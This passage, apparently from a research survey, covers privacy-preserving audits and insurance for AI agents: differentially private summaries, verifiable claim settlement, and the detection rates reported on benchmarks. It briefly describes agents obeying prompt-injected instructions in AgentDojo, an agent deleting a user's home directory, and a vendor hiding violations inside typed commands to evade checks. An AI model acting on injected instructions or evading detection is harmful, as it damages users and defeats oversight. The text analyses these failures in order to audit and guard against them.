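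Missing data could distort an audit more than noise. In audits that used individual records without noise, the researchers deleted 1% of the values of the model's five most important inputs, but only for the disadvantaged group. On average, just 72% of estimates then stayed within the range. A vendor whose log loses entries mainly for one kind of customer or payment could mislead an auditor in a similar way, however little noise it adds.

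Synthetic data did worst. Instead of publishing counts, an organisation can train a program on the real records and release artificial ones that resemble them. Zaccour and colleagues tried four such programs, and all four understated any disparity in the real data. Data from PrivBayes, the one built around differential privacy, always made the model appear to treat both groups equally. When the disparity was large, fewer than 1% of estimates from each program with tabulated results fell within the range. A vendor that gave an auditor synthetic shopping sessions could therefore hide a pattern of violations without intending to.

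A table of an agent's violations is also harder to fill in than a confusion matrix. The datasets already included each person's outcome, but someone has to judge whether the agent broke the rule in each session, and a program can't always do that.

### Summaries in words

A count covers only what somebody thought to measure. To find out what else is in their records, AI companies have language models read conversations and describe the common patterns.

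Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, summarizes conversations in four stages. One model describes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions and drops small groups. A second model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, and a third checks the summaries for private information. *Clio* (2024) reports that the system recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, and that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the results.

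These results are reassuring but don't guarantee privacy, because each stage depends on a model following instructions or on a group being large enough. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats and shows that private details can leak through all of these layers. Kairouz works at Google and co-wrote *Urania*, which presents Google's alternative.

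*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) changes the stages so that differential privacy covers the whole process. A private clustering method groups the conversations, and the software drops any group whose noisy size is too small. The software then samples conversations from each remaining group, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. A model writes the summary from these keywords alone, so it has no private text to repeat even if it fails to follow its instructions.

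Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, and Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work. The privacy budgets are also large. The setting they call "high privacy" has a total ε of 5, with 2 for the groups and 1 each for their sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list. At ε = 5, differential privacy still allows a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to detect a particular conversation up to 99% of the time. Actual leakage may be far lower, and in their own attack test Urania was more robust than a simplified copy of Clio.

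Even at that budget, most of the detail disappeared. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and checked how many topics from the simplified Clio's summaries it also found:

| Total ε | Topics found | Groups summarised |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not stated |
| 17 | 72% | About 3,700 |
| 5 | 8% | About 300 |

With a smaller privacy budget, the clustering method found fewer usable groups and placed many of their centres far from any real conversation. Liu and colleagues suspect that some kinds of conversation are lost entirely but could not tell which.

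Given a conversation and both systems' summaries of it, a language model preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, perhaps because the keywords kept them short. But when it scored each summary separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. For an adjudicator, coverage of topics matters more than readability. If a summary never mentions payments to unlisted shops, there may have been none, or the noise may have removed the topic.

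*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google used Urania to study real requests to its image generator. Urania suits this study because missing a rare kind of image would not affect the outcome of a dispute, such as whether someone gets a refund.

### Summaries that answer set questions

A later Google system is closer to what an adjudicator needs because it starts from a list of questions. In *SHIP* (2026), Chen, Ni and colleagues use a language model to identify the facts the questions depend on. For medical chats, these might be the patient's main symptom and the test the doctor suggested. Another model sorts every conversation into categories for each fact. The system then publishes a table of artificial records that approximately preserves how often the categories occur together, with differential privacy throughout. Anyone can use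 the table to answer the questions, and further questions cause no additional privacy loss.

Chen and colleagues tested SHIP by giving an AI agent only the published material and checking its answers against the real data. On WildChat, a public collection of chats, the agent's answers to questions with a definite answer were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate with SHIP than with the best earlier method. On open-ended questions, its F1 score was 9.0 points higher.

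SHIP's table is also synthetic data, the form of release that failed in *Access Denied*. It may do better because it preserves the combinations of facts that the questions need instead of imitating whole records, but that needs to be tested on the claims in dispute. The noise can also hide rare categories. SHIP uses a language model's general knowledge to suggest categories that are likely missing, which would help only if the violation were among the suggestions.

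Questions about long sequences, such as conversations that keep changing topic, remained difficult for SHIP. This could matter for agents, because the meaning of an action can depend on an earlier one. Chen and colleagues also leave out questions about individual records, which they consider less compatible with privacy, so SHIP wouldn't help the boots customer.

In all of these systems, the numbers depend on how a language model interprets the conversations. Biswas and Cormode's protocol can prove that the vendor added the numbers correctly, but not that the model interpreted the conversations correctly. According to Chen and colleagues, Google has another system that runs the model in a trusted execution environment and then adds noise to the totals. Even with that system, outsiders could check only which model was used, not whether its interpretations were correct.

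### A study of coding agents without formal privacy

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study its usage data through Clio. One of them, METR, is using sessions with the coding agent Claude Code to estimate how much time such agents save, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). METR received summaries of about 250,000 sessions from April and May but never saw the sessions. The sessions are records of agents' work, but Clio adds no noise, and METR was not testing a claim about what any agent had done.

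Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the three groups' results and failed. They did link one summary to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit assumed too weak an attacker, while Anthropic considers their kind of attack impractical.

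Anthropic also acknowledges that readers can sometimes work out a number it has suppressed. If a group has 100 conversations, and the published figures show that user frustration was "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%, the remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it exposes an identifiable person or group. Differential privacy would prevent this deduction by adding random noise to all three figures.

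According to the appendix, researchers should not treat a group's size as a measure of how often something happens. If researchers ask the model for a problem in every conversation, it will find one. It also tends to overstate minor issues, and may label an unhedged answer "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. In Anthropic's original tests, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly match their group's description, but those tests covered topics, not judgments about the AI's behaviour.

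Errors of this kind can easily be larger than the noise. Suppose a language model checks March's 10,000 sessions for a violation that can be recognised only by reading the session, and it finds all 83 real ones but wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. It would report about 182 violations, which would appear to contradict a true 1% claim. Noise at ε = 0.5 would change that figure by about six.

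Anthropic points out that the model's mistakes are hard to catch when nobody may read the conversations, because the usual remedy is to have people check some of its answers. Its partners tried their questions on WildChat first, and some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic recommends using questions with fixed answers to measure frequencies. In a dispute, an auditor could read the sessions of customers who consented and roughly estimate the model's error rate, although those customers might not be typical.

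None of the studies described here tested whether a differentially private summary of agents' traces settles a claim correctly. METR's study used agents' records but had no formal privacy guarantee. SHIP had such a guarantee and a suitable test, but it used chats instead of agents' records.

### When readers pool their answers

A per-account privacy budget also assumes that people don't combine results from several accounts. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, studies services that search an organisation's documents and pass the relevant ones to a language model. Some designs add noise to the search scores and limit what each account can learn to a fixed ε. But one person can open many accounts, or several users can share their results.

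Each account gets fresh noise. For the kind of noise Burnat considers, the combined ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of accounts. If each account has ε = 1, this approximation gives a combined ε of about 3.16 for ten accounts and 7.07 for fifty. Burnat's full upper bound is higher, about 3.9 for ten accounts and 10.7 for fifty.

Burnat also proposes a way to audit such a service without seeing its documents. The provider commits to its software and to a ledger of queries, and states the largest number of colluding accounts it allows for. The verifier checks that the service adds noise before it chooses documents, and reports an ε for groups up to that size. The verifier needs receipts from at least one account outside the colluding group to test whether the ledger is complete, much as an adjudicator needs a second record to check an agent's log. The audit does not cover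 larger groups or what the language model reveals in its answers. It also checks only a promise about privacy, so it does not verify claims about what an agent did.

The shopping vendor would have the same difficulty if ten business partners each asked for March's violation count and compared the answers. The vendor can avoid this by drawing the noise once and giving all of them the same number.

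### Hiding who prompted an audit

An audit can expose a whistleblower before it produces any findings. If a vendor's employee tells a regulator that the company deletes awkward log entries, and auditors arrive the next week, the vendor may guess who talked. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) applies differential privacy to the auditor's choice of whom to investigate.

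The audits use ε = 0, so δ alone limits the leak and doesn't have to be tiny. For any test the company applies to the full sequence of audits, the chance of detecting a particular report can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most δ. With δ = 0.1, a company that began with even odds on whether someone had filed a report could raise its chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 55%.

A simple way for the auditor to achieve this is to sometimes ignore the reports and pick a company at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this method is almost useless, because it can beat purely random choice by no more than δ. In their alternative, the auditor keeps a noisy running count of reports about each company, audits the one with the highest noisy count, and then restarts that company's count.

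Suppose an auditor plans twelve audits, has two companies to choose from and sets δ = 0.1. If one company has ten more reports than the other, the formula in the paper gives about a 10% chance that the first audit goes to the company with fewer reports. With the simple method, the chance would be at least 40%. The advantage grows with the gap in reports, but a single tip about a company nobody else has reported would barely affect the choice.

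Richter and Kusner tested the method only in simulations because they could not obtain data from real audits. The method assumes that the auditor keeps the reports secret, and its protection weakens in proportion to the number of reports one person files. The protection also covers only the choice of which company to audit. If the auditor then asks for a log file that only three employees knew about, the request may identify the whistleblower.

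## How well claims are settled in systems tested so far

Hua and colleagues built a verifiable agent insurance system that could handle the boots dispute from complaint to refund. One of its ready-made promises is that an agent pays only merchants on an approved list. In tests on 709 runs in which an agent had broken a rule, the system detected a violation in 63.6%, or 79.8% when the agents kept better records. These rates varied widely between kinds of claims, and the customer's chance of a refund also depends on whether she notices the violation and can afford to complain.

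### From promise to payment

For the boots, the system would work as follows:

1. The vendor registers a promise on a public blockchain. The promise is a program that reads a trace and returns "satisfied" or "violated". The vendor supplies the list of approved merchants, sets a payout and deposits money to cover it. It also commits to the program and the list by publishing their hashes there.
2. Software in the agent's harness records every tool call and permission decision. Before each call, it sends the customer's device a signed hash announcing the call, and it runs the call only after the device has stored the hash.
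3. If the customer thinks the agent broke the promise, she files a challenge that names the session and the promise. She attaches her latest signed hash and posts a bond.
4. The vendor has three days to send the trace and the merchant list to an independent verifier, who checks them against the hashes and runs the program.
5. If the program returns "violated", the customer receives the payout and gets her bond back. If it returns "satisfied", the vendor keeps her bond. If the vendor sends nothing, or the trace doesn't match the hashes, the customer wins by default.

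Under Zhao's rule, a missing trace would make the claim undecidable. Here the vendor pays if the trace is missing, because it was responsible for keeping the record, so a payout doesn't prove that the agent broke its promise. But if the trace is intact and never recorded the relevant fact, the program finds no violation and the customer loses her bond.

Hua and colleagues filed 16 test challenges about simple file-writing tasks on Base, a low-cost blockchain. Fifteen verdicts were correct. In the remaining case, the vendor had deleted a forbidden action from its records before committing to them, and the user had no signed hash, so the verifier found no violation. When the user did have a signed hash, the same kind of deletion failed and the user won.

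The signed hashes protect records only if the recording software works as intended. That software runs on the vendor's machines, and Hua and colleagues assume that the vendor installs it faithfully and that the agent can't bypass it.

The system adds little cost or delay. Recording a session cost less than a cent in blockchain fees, and a challenge and its verdict together cost about 0.7 cents. Recording added less than 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or less than 80 with the signed hashes. For a trace of 10,000 records, the vendor took 0.4 seconds to sign and send the evidence, and the verifier took 0.3 seconds to reach a verdict.

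### Results on three benchmarks

Hua and colleagues ran agents on three existing sets of test tasks and wrote promises for each. AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. In τ³-bench, customer-service agents deal with simulated airline and shop customers under a written policy. ClawsBench gives agents office tasks, such as sharing files.

They first applied the promises to what the agents already logged, then changed τ³-bench and ClawsBench to log more. In τ³-bench, for example, they gave the agent a tool that asks the customer to approve one exact action and stores the answer as a separate record.

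| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation | Detected, original logs | Detected, fuller logs | False alarms, original logs | False alarms, fuller logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | Not tested | 7 of 97 | Not tested |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | Not tested | 9 of 97 | Not tested |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
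| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7% | 7.4% |

The overall figures for fuller logs reuse AgentDojo's original results. AgentDojo also supplies 60% of the violating runs, which raises the average. On the other two benchmarks combined, the system caught 18% of violating runs with the original logs and 59% with the fuller ones. All of the improvement came from τ³-bench, mostly from recording the customer's approval of each action.

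Some of the AgentDojo promises were also easier to write than a vendor's would be. One forbids messages containing the phishing link used in the attack, which a vendor wouldn't know in advance. Others limit payments and messages to recipients already in the user's data, which a vendor could realistically promise.

For AgentDojo, a run counted as a violation if the benchmark's own check found that the attack had succeeded. For the other two benchmarks, three language models labelled each run, and the majority label was used. Two people then labelled 30 runs from each of these two and resolved their disagreements. The models' majority label matched theirs on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. But the models had found only one of the five violations that the people found in the ClawsBench sample. The 37.5% for ClawsBench is weak evidence because it is based on only eight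 labelled violations and the labels are so unreliable.

A run counts as detected if the system flags any violation in it, but a customer has to name the promise she thinks the agent broke. The system flagged 49 τ³-bench runs using the original logs, and in 44 of them it identified a rule that the labelling models also considered broken. The tests also left out the step in which a customer notices that something went wrong, and the program runs only if she files a challenge.

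With the fuller logs, the system raised 22 false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had given permission only in ordinary language. One user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed her address into the request. The system flagged the email because her address wasn't on the structured list of recipients. The boots customer could win a refund in the same way if she had named the shop to the agent in the chat but never added it to her list. The other seven came from rules that were ambiguous about, for example, whether an agent must open a file before sharing it when the user has already chosen it.

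False alarms could also swamp a count for the vendor's 1% claim, just as a language model's misreadings could. At the average rate for the original logs, the program would wrongly flag more than 600 of March's 10,000 sessions. A program that only compares merchants with a list would probably do much better, because the merchants and the list are already structured data. The vendor would still have to measure the program's error rate before anyone relied on the count.

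### The verifier still reads everything

The blockchain holds only hashes, so the public never sees a trace, but the verifier receives the whole session trace and the complete merchant list. In the boots dispute, that includes the tablets, the brother's address and every shop the customer has approved. Hua and colleagues didn't measure how much a verifier learns, though they mention that a zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted verifier.

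Two design choices make this disclosure wider than it needs to be. A challenge identifies a session but not a payment, so the program has to check every payment in the session. The hashes on the blockchain also cover the records as a single list, so the verifier needs every record to recompute a hash.

The vendor could disclose less by using the hashes on the customer's device. The software hashes each record separately before adding it to that chain, so the vendor could show the payment record and only the hashes of the others. If the challenge also named the $80 payment, the verifier could settle it from that one record and the merchant list. Hua and colleagues don't propose this change, which would also need salted hashes.

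Structured records should also make narrow disclosure easier, although nobody has tested this. When a customer's approval exists only as a sentence in a chat, an adjudicator has to read the chat to find it and check that the customer didn't later withdraw it. If the approval is instead a separate record listing the tool, the arguments and the time, the adjudicator can compare it with the payment without reading the chat. The vendor can also salt and open each field of such a record separately. The change that raised detection on τ³-bench from 18% to 60% might therefore also reduce what an adjudicator has to read.

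More structure can also put more private data in the log. The fuller τ³-bench records included customers' reasons for cancelling, which for a flight may be an illness or a death. Structure doesn't help with every rule either. In 81 of the runs where the system still missed a violation, the question was whether the agent had told the customer something that came from neither the customer nor its tools, and answering that requires understanding the conversation.

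A promise also can't check effects that a tool call doesn't record. Hua and colleagues describe an agent that mistakenly deleted a user's home directory with a single command. A promise could have required approval of that exact command, but the record wouldn't show which files the command would delete.

### Repairing the damage before paying

A vendor can easily refund $80, but when an agent deletes part of a company's database, nobody knows what the mistake cost until somebody repairs the database. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a system called Recourse for such cases.

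Before the agent acts, a contract specifies what the agent may change, how to undo a mistake, which losses qualify and how to calculate the payout. The operator also locks up a bond. If the action goes wrong, the software first tries to repair the damage, for example by restoring a saved copy of the database. The bond then pays for any remaining loss, up to a cap. A claim backed by objective evidence succeeds unless someone posts a bond and challenges it within a set period. Less clear-cut claims go to arbitrators. Recourse doesn't cover leaks of private data or irreversible transfers, because nobody can undo them or limit the loss in advance.

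The evidence is two signed receipts instead of a trace. One identifies the action and the resource and includes hashes of the data before and after. The other records the repair and the remaining loss. Sending a verifier these receipts is much closer to least privilege than sending the whole session, but Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test what the receipts reveal.

Tests of Recourse mainly used simulated database actions with deliberately injected failures. Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by an average of 49.8% (± 12.6 percentage points) compared with permission checks and local repair alone. Ordinary escrow, in which one company holds the money and applies the same payout rule, produced exactly the same losses as Recourse. The advantage of Recourse's blockchain is that no single company can keep the money or block a challenge.

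In one set of tests, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts covered only 1,198 units of that reduction. The other 1,332 units of harm never occurred because Recourse let fewer actions run.

The 49.8% also cannot be compared with Hua and colleagues' 63.6% as a detection rate, because the software in the Recourse tests had a record of which failures it had injected, whereas Hua and colleagues had to find violations that agents committed during a task. Recourse sent all ten types of injected fault to the right process, but the researchers wrote the faults, labels and sorting rules themselves.

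The software was also tested on local copies of a database, a code repository and a cloud service. Every receipt in those tests came from the operator's own software. Under Recourse's rules, such a receipt isn't independent enough for automatic payment, so the claim would go to arbitration. For a receipt to be independent, the database or cloud provider would have to sign it, which the software doesn't yet support.

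Automatic payment also depends on someone checking the claims. When nobody challenged inflated claims in the simulation, losses rose to about five times the baseline. With equal bonds, a rational outsider challenges a claim only if they are more than 50% sure it is false, or slightly surer if checking costs money. Outsiders need to see the evidence to become that sure, which conflicts with privacy. Letting only a few appointed auditors read the receipts would protect more data but leave fewer people able to object.

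Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that an uncontested claim on the Base network would cost $278 in fees, or 28% of a $1,000 payout cap. That estimate assumes a price for computation thousands of times higher than Hua and colleagues paid on the same network. At the price they paid, the fees would be about three cents.

### Hu and Chen's game

Neither system has been tested to see whether the threat of paying makes agents behave better. Hu and Chen instead analyse the question by modelling their insurance scheme as a game between the agent, the insurer and the user. If the agent misbehaves, it gains G and the user loses L. If the insurer refuses a claim and the user escalates it, both post a bond B, and the loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee F.

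Honest behaviour by everyone is an equilibrium of this game if three conditions hold:

- 2L + B > F, so that a user with a valid claim is better off escalating than giving up.
- S_I ≥ L, where S_I is the insurer's stake, so that the insurer can pay.
- S_A + V > G, where S_A is the agent's stake and V is the value of its future business, so that the agent loses more than it gains by misbehaving.

The proof works backwards from the last move. A user with a valid claim will escalate it if the insurer refuses to pay, and the insurer will then lose the case and owe the bond and the fee as well as the claim, so it pays at once. The agent behaves because it expects the insurer to pay valid claims, and so expects to lose its stake and future business if it misbehaves.

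The payoffs in the proof don't quite match the rules. Under the rules, the losing side pays the fee, but in the proof a user who wins her claim has a payoff of L + B − F, which charges her the fee too. The proof also counts her compensation as a gain without subtracting the loss it covers, although it does subtract that loss if she drops the claim.

Under the stated rules, a winning user recovers her loss L and receives the insurer's bond B, so she ends up B ahead, whereas dropping the claim leaves her L behind. Escalating is therefore better by L + B, whatever the fee F, and the first condition is unnecessary. The corrections don't change the insurer's or the agent's choices, so the result still holds. If winners had to pay the fee, the condition would be L + B > F, which is stricter than the published one.

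### When the verifier makes mistakes

Hu and Chen assume a verifier that never errs. Suppose instead that the system catches a misbehaving agent with probability q. The agent keeps its gain either way but loses its stake and future business only if caught, so deterrence requires

q × (S_A + V) > G.

The stake and future business must be worth more than 1.57 times the gain at 63.6%, and more than 1.25 times at 79.8%. They must be worth about 5.6 times the gain at the 18% that Hua and colleagues found on τ³-bench with the original logs.

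False alarms raise these multiples, because an honest agent that may lose its stake anyway has less reason to stay honest. If someone challenged every session and false alarms occurred at the benchmark rates, the multiples would rise from 1.57 to 1.76 with the original logs and from 1.25 to 1.38 with the fuller ones.

Errors also change the user's and the insurer's choices. Suppose each bond in the boots dispute is $20 and the fee is $30. If the customer escalates a valid claim and wins, she ends up $20 ahead. If the verifier wrongly rejects it, she ends up $130 behind, compared with $80 if she had dropped it. Escalating is worthwhile only if the verifier has more than a one-in-three chance of upholding her claim. If the chance is 18%, she loses less on average by dropping it, even though it is valid.

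In this example, the insurer can pay her $80 immediately or refuse. Refusing costs $130 if the verifier upholds the claim and earns $20 if it doesn't. If the verifier has a 63.6% chance of upholding a valid claim, the expected cost of refusing is about $75, so an insurer that ignored its reputation and the agent's deductible would refuse a claim it knew to be valid. Better records raise that chance to 79.8% and the expected cost to almost $100, which is enough to make the same insurer pay.

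The benchmark violations were mostly mistakes or successful attacks by outsiders, so these rates don't apply to an agent or vendor that is trying to avoid detection. A vendor that knows every promise can choose a violation the program can't detect, such as an action hidden inside a typed command. The chance q of detecting that violation may be close to zero, and no realistic stake would then deter the vendor.

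The condition that the insurer can pay covers only one loss at a time, but a faulty update could break the approval rule in hundreds of sessions on the same evening. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulations, a bond of ten times the payout cap covered bursts of up to eight failures but not sixteen. Hua and colleagues point out that a dishonest vendor could also empty its own deposit by causing violations in sessions it controls and collecting the payouts before real customers file.

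### How commercial insurers get the logs

More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in ordinary policies not designed for agents, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies in August, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026).

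Few full wordings of the new policies are public, so it is hard to establish how they give insurers access to agents' logs. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) offers a model clause that requires the insured company, as a condition of payment, to preserve relevant prompts, tool traces, access logs and approval records "where reasonably available". Zhu adds that insurers must take account of privacy, legal privilege and limits on sending data abroad. The clause is an illustration rather than a quotation from a policy on sale, and it does not specify how much of the preserved material the insurer may read.

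Zhu's clause, like Hua and colleagues' default payout, penalises the company that failed to keep the records. In verifiable agent insurance, a vendor that loses the trace has to pay the customer, whereas under Zhu's clause it loses its insurance cover. That doesn't help the customer and may leave the vendor less able to pay a claim. The clause also gives companies a reason to keep more private data than they need, in case an insurer later considers it relevant.

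*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an industry report with contributors from insurers and AI companies, recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. If the insurer trusts whoever writes it, the forensic report could contain the relevant findings without the full logs, much like a least-privilege audit. The paper also suggests that insurers work with the companies that supply the underlying models to monitor policyholders' AI use and controls. Depending on what those companies share, insurers could get information about many customers who never make a claim.

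Fixed rules would make it easier to say in advance which records a claim needs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes classifying losses by fixed rules that customers, insurers and regulators could all inspect, and using language models and people only for review.

Certification doesn't guarantee usable evidence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures agents, has a standard called AIUC-1 that requires logs to support investigations and audits. According to myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a company would typically use a screenshot of its logging code or settings to prove it meets this requirement. The screenshot shows that the company has set up logging, but not that the logs are complete.

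Even complete logs may be scattered. Naicker, who heads a technology company, warns in the opinion piece *AI agents leave insurers with no clear claims trail* that reconstructing one action can mean collecting records from several systems that were never designed to work together. Each system may also hold private data unrelated to the claim.

Some insurance policies may not need individual traces. Zhu describes a product from Mosaic and Munich Re that pays when an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed threshold. A claim on this policy depends on a rate, so a differentially private summary could in principle support it if the system handles enough cases and someone other than the insured company checks the measurements.
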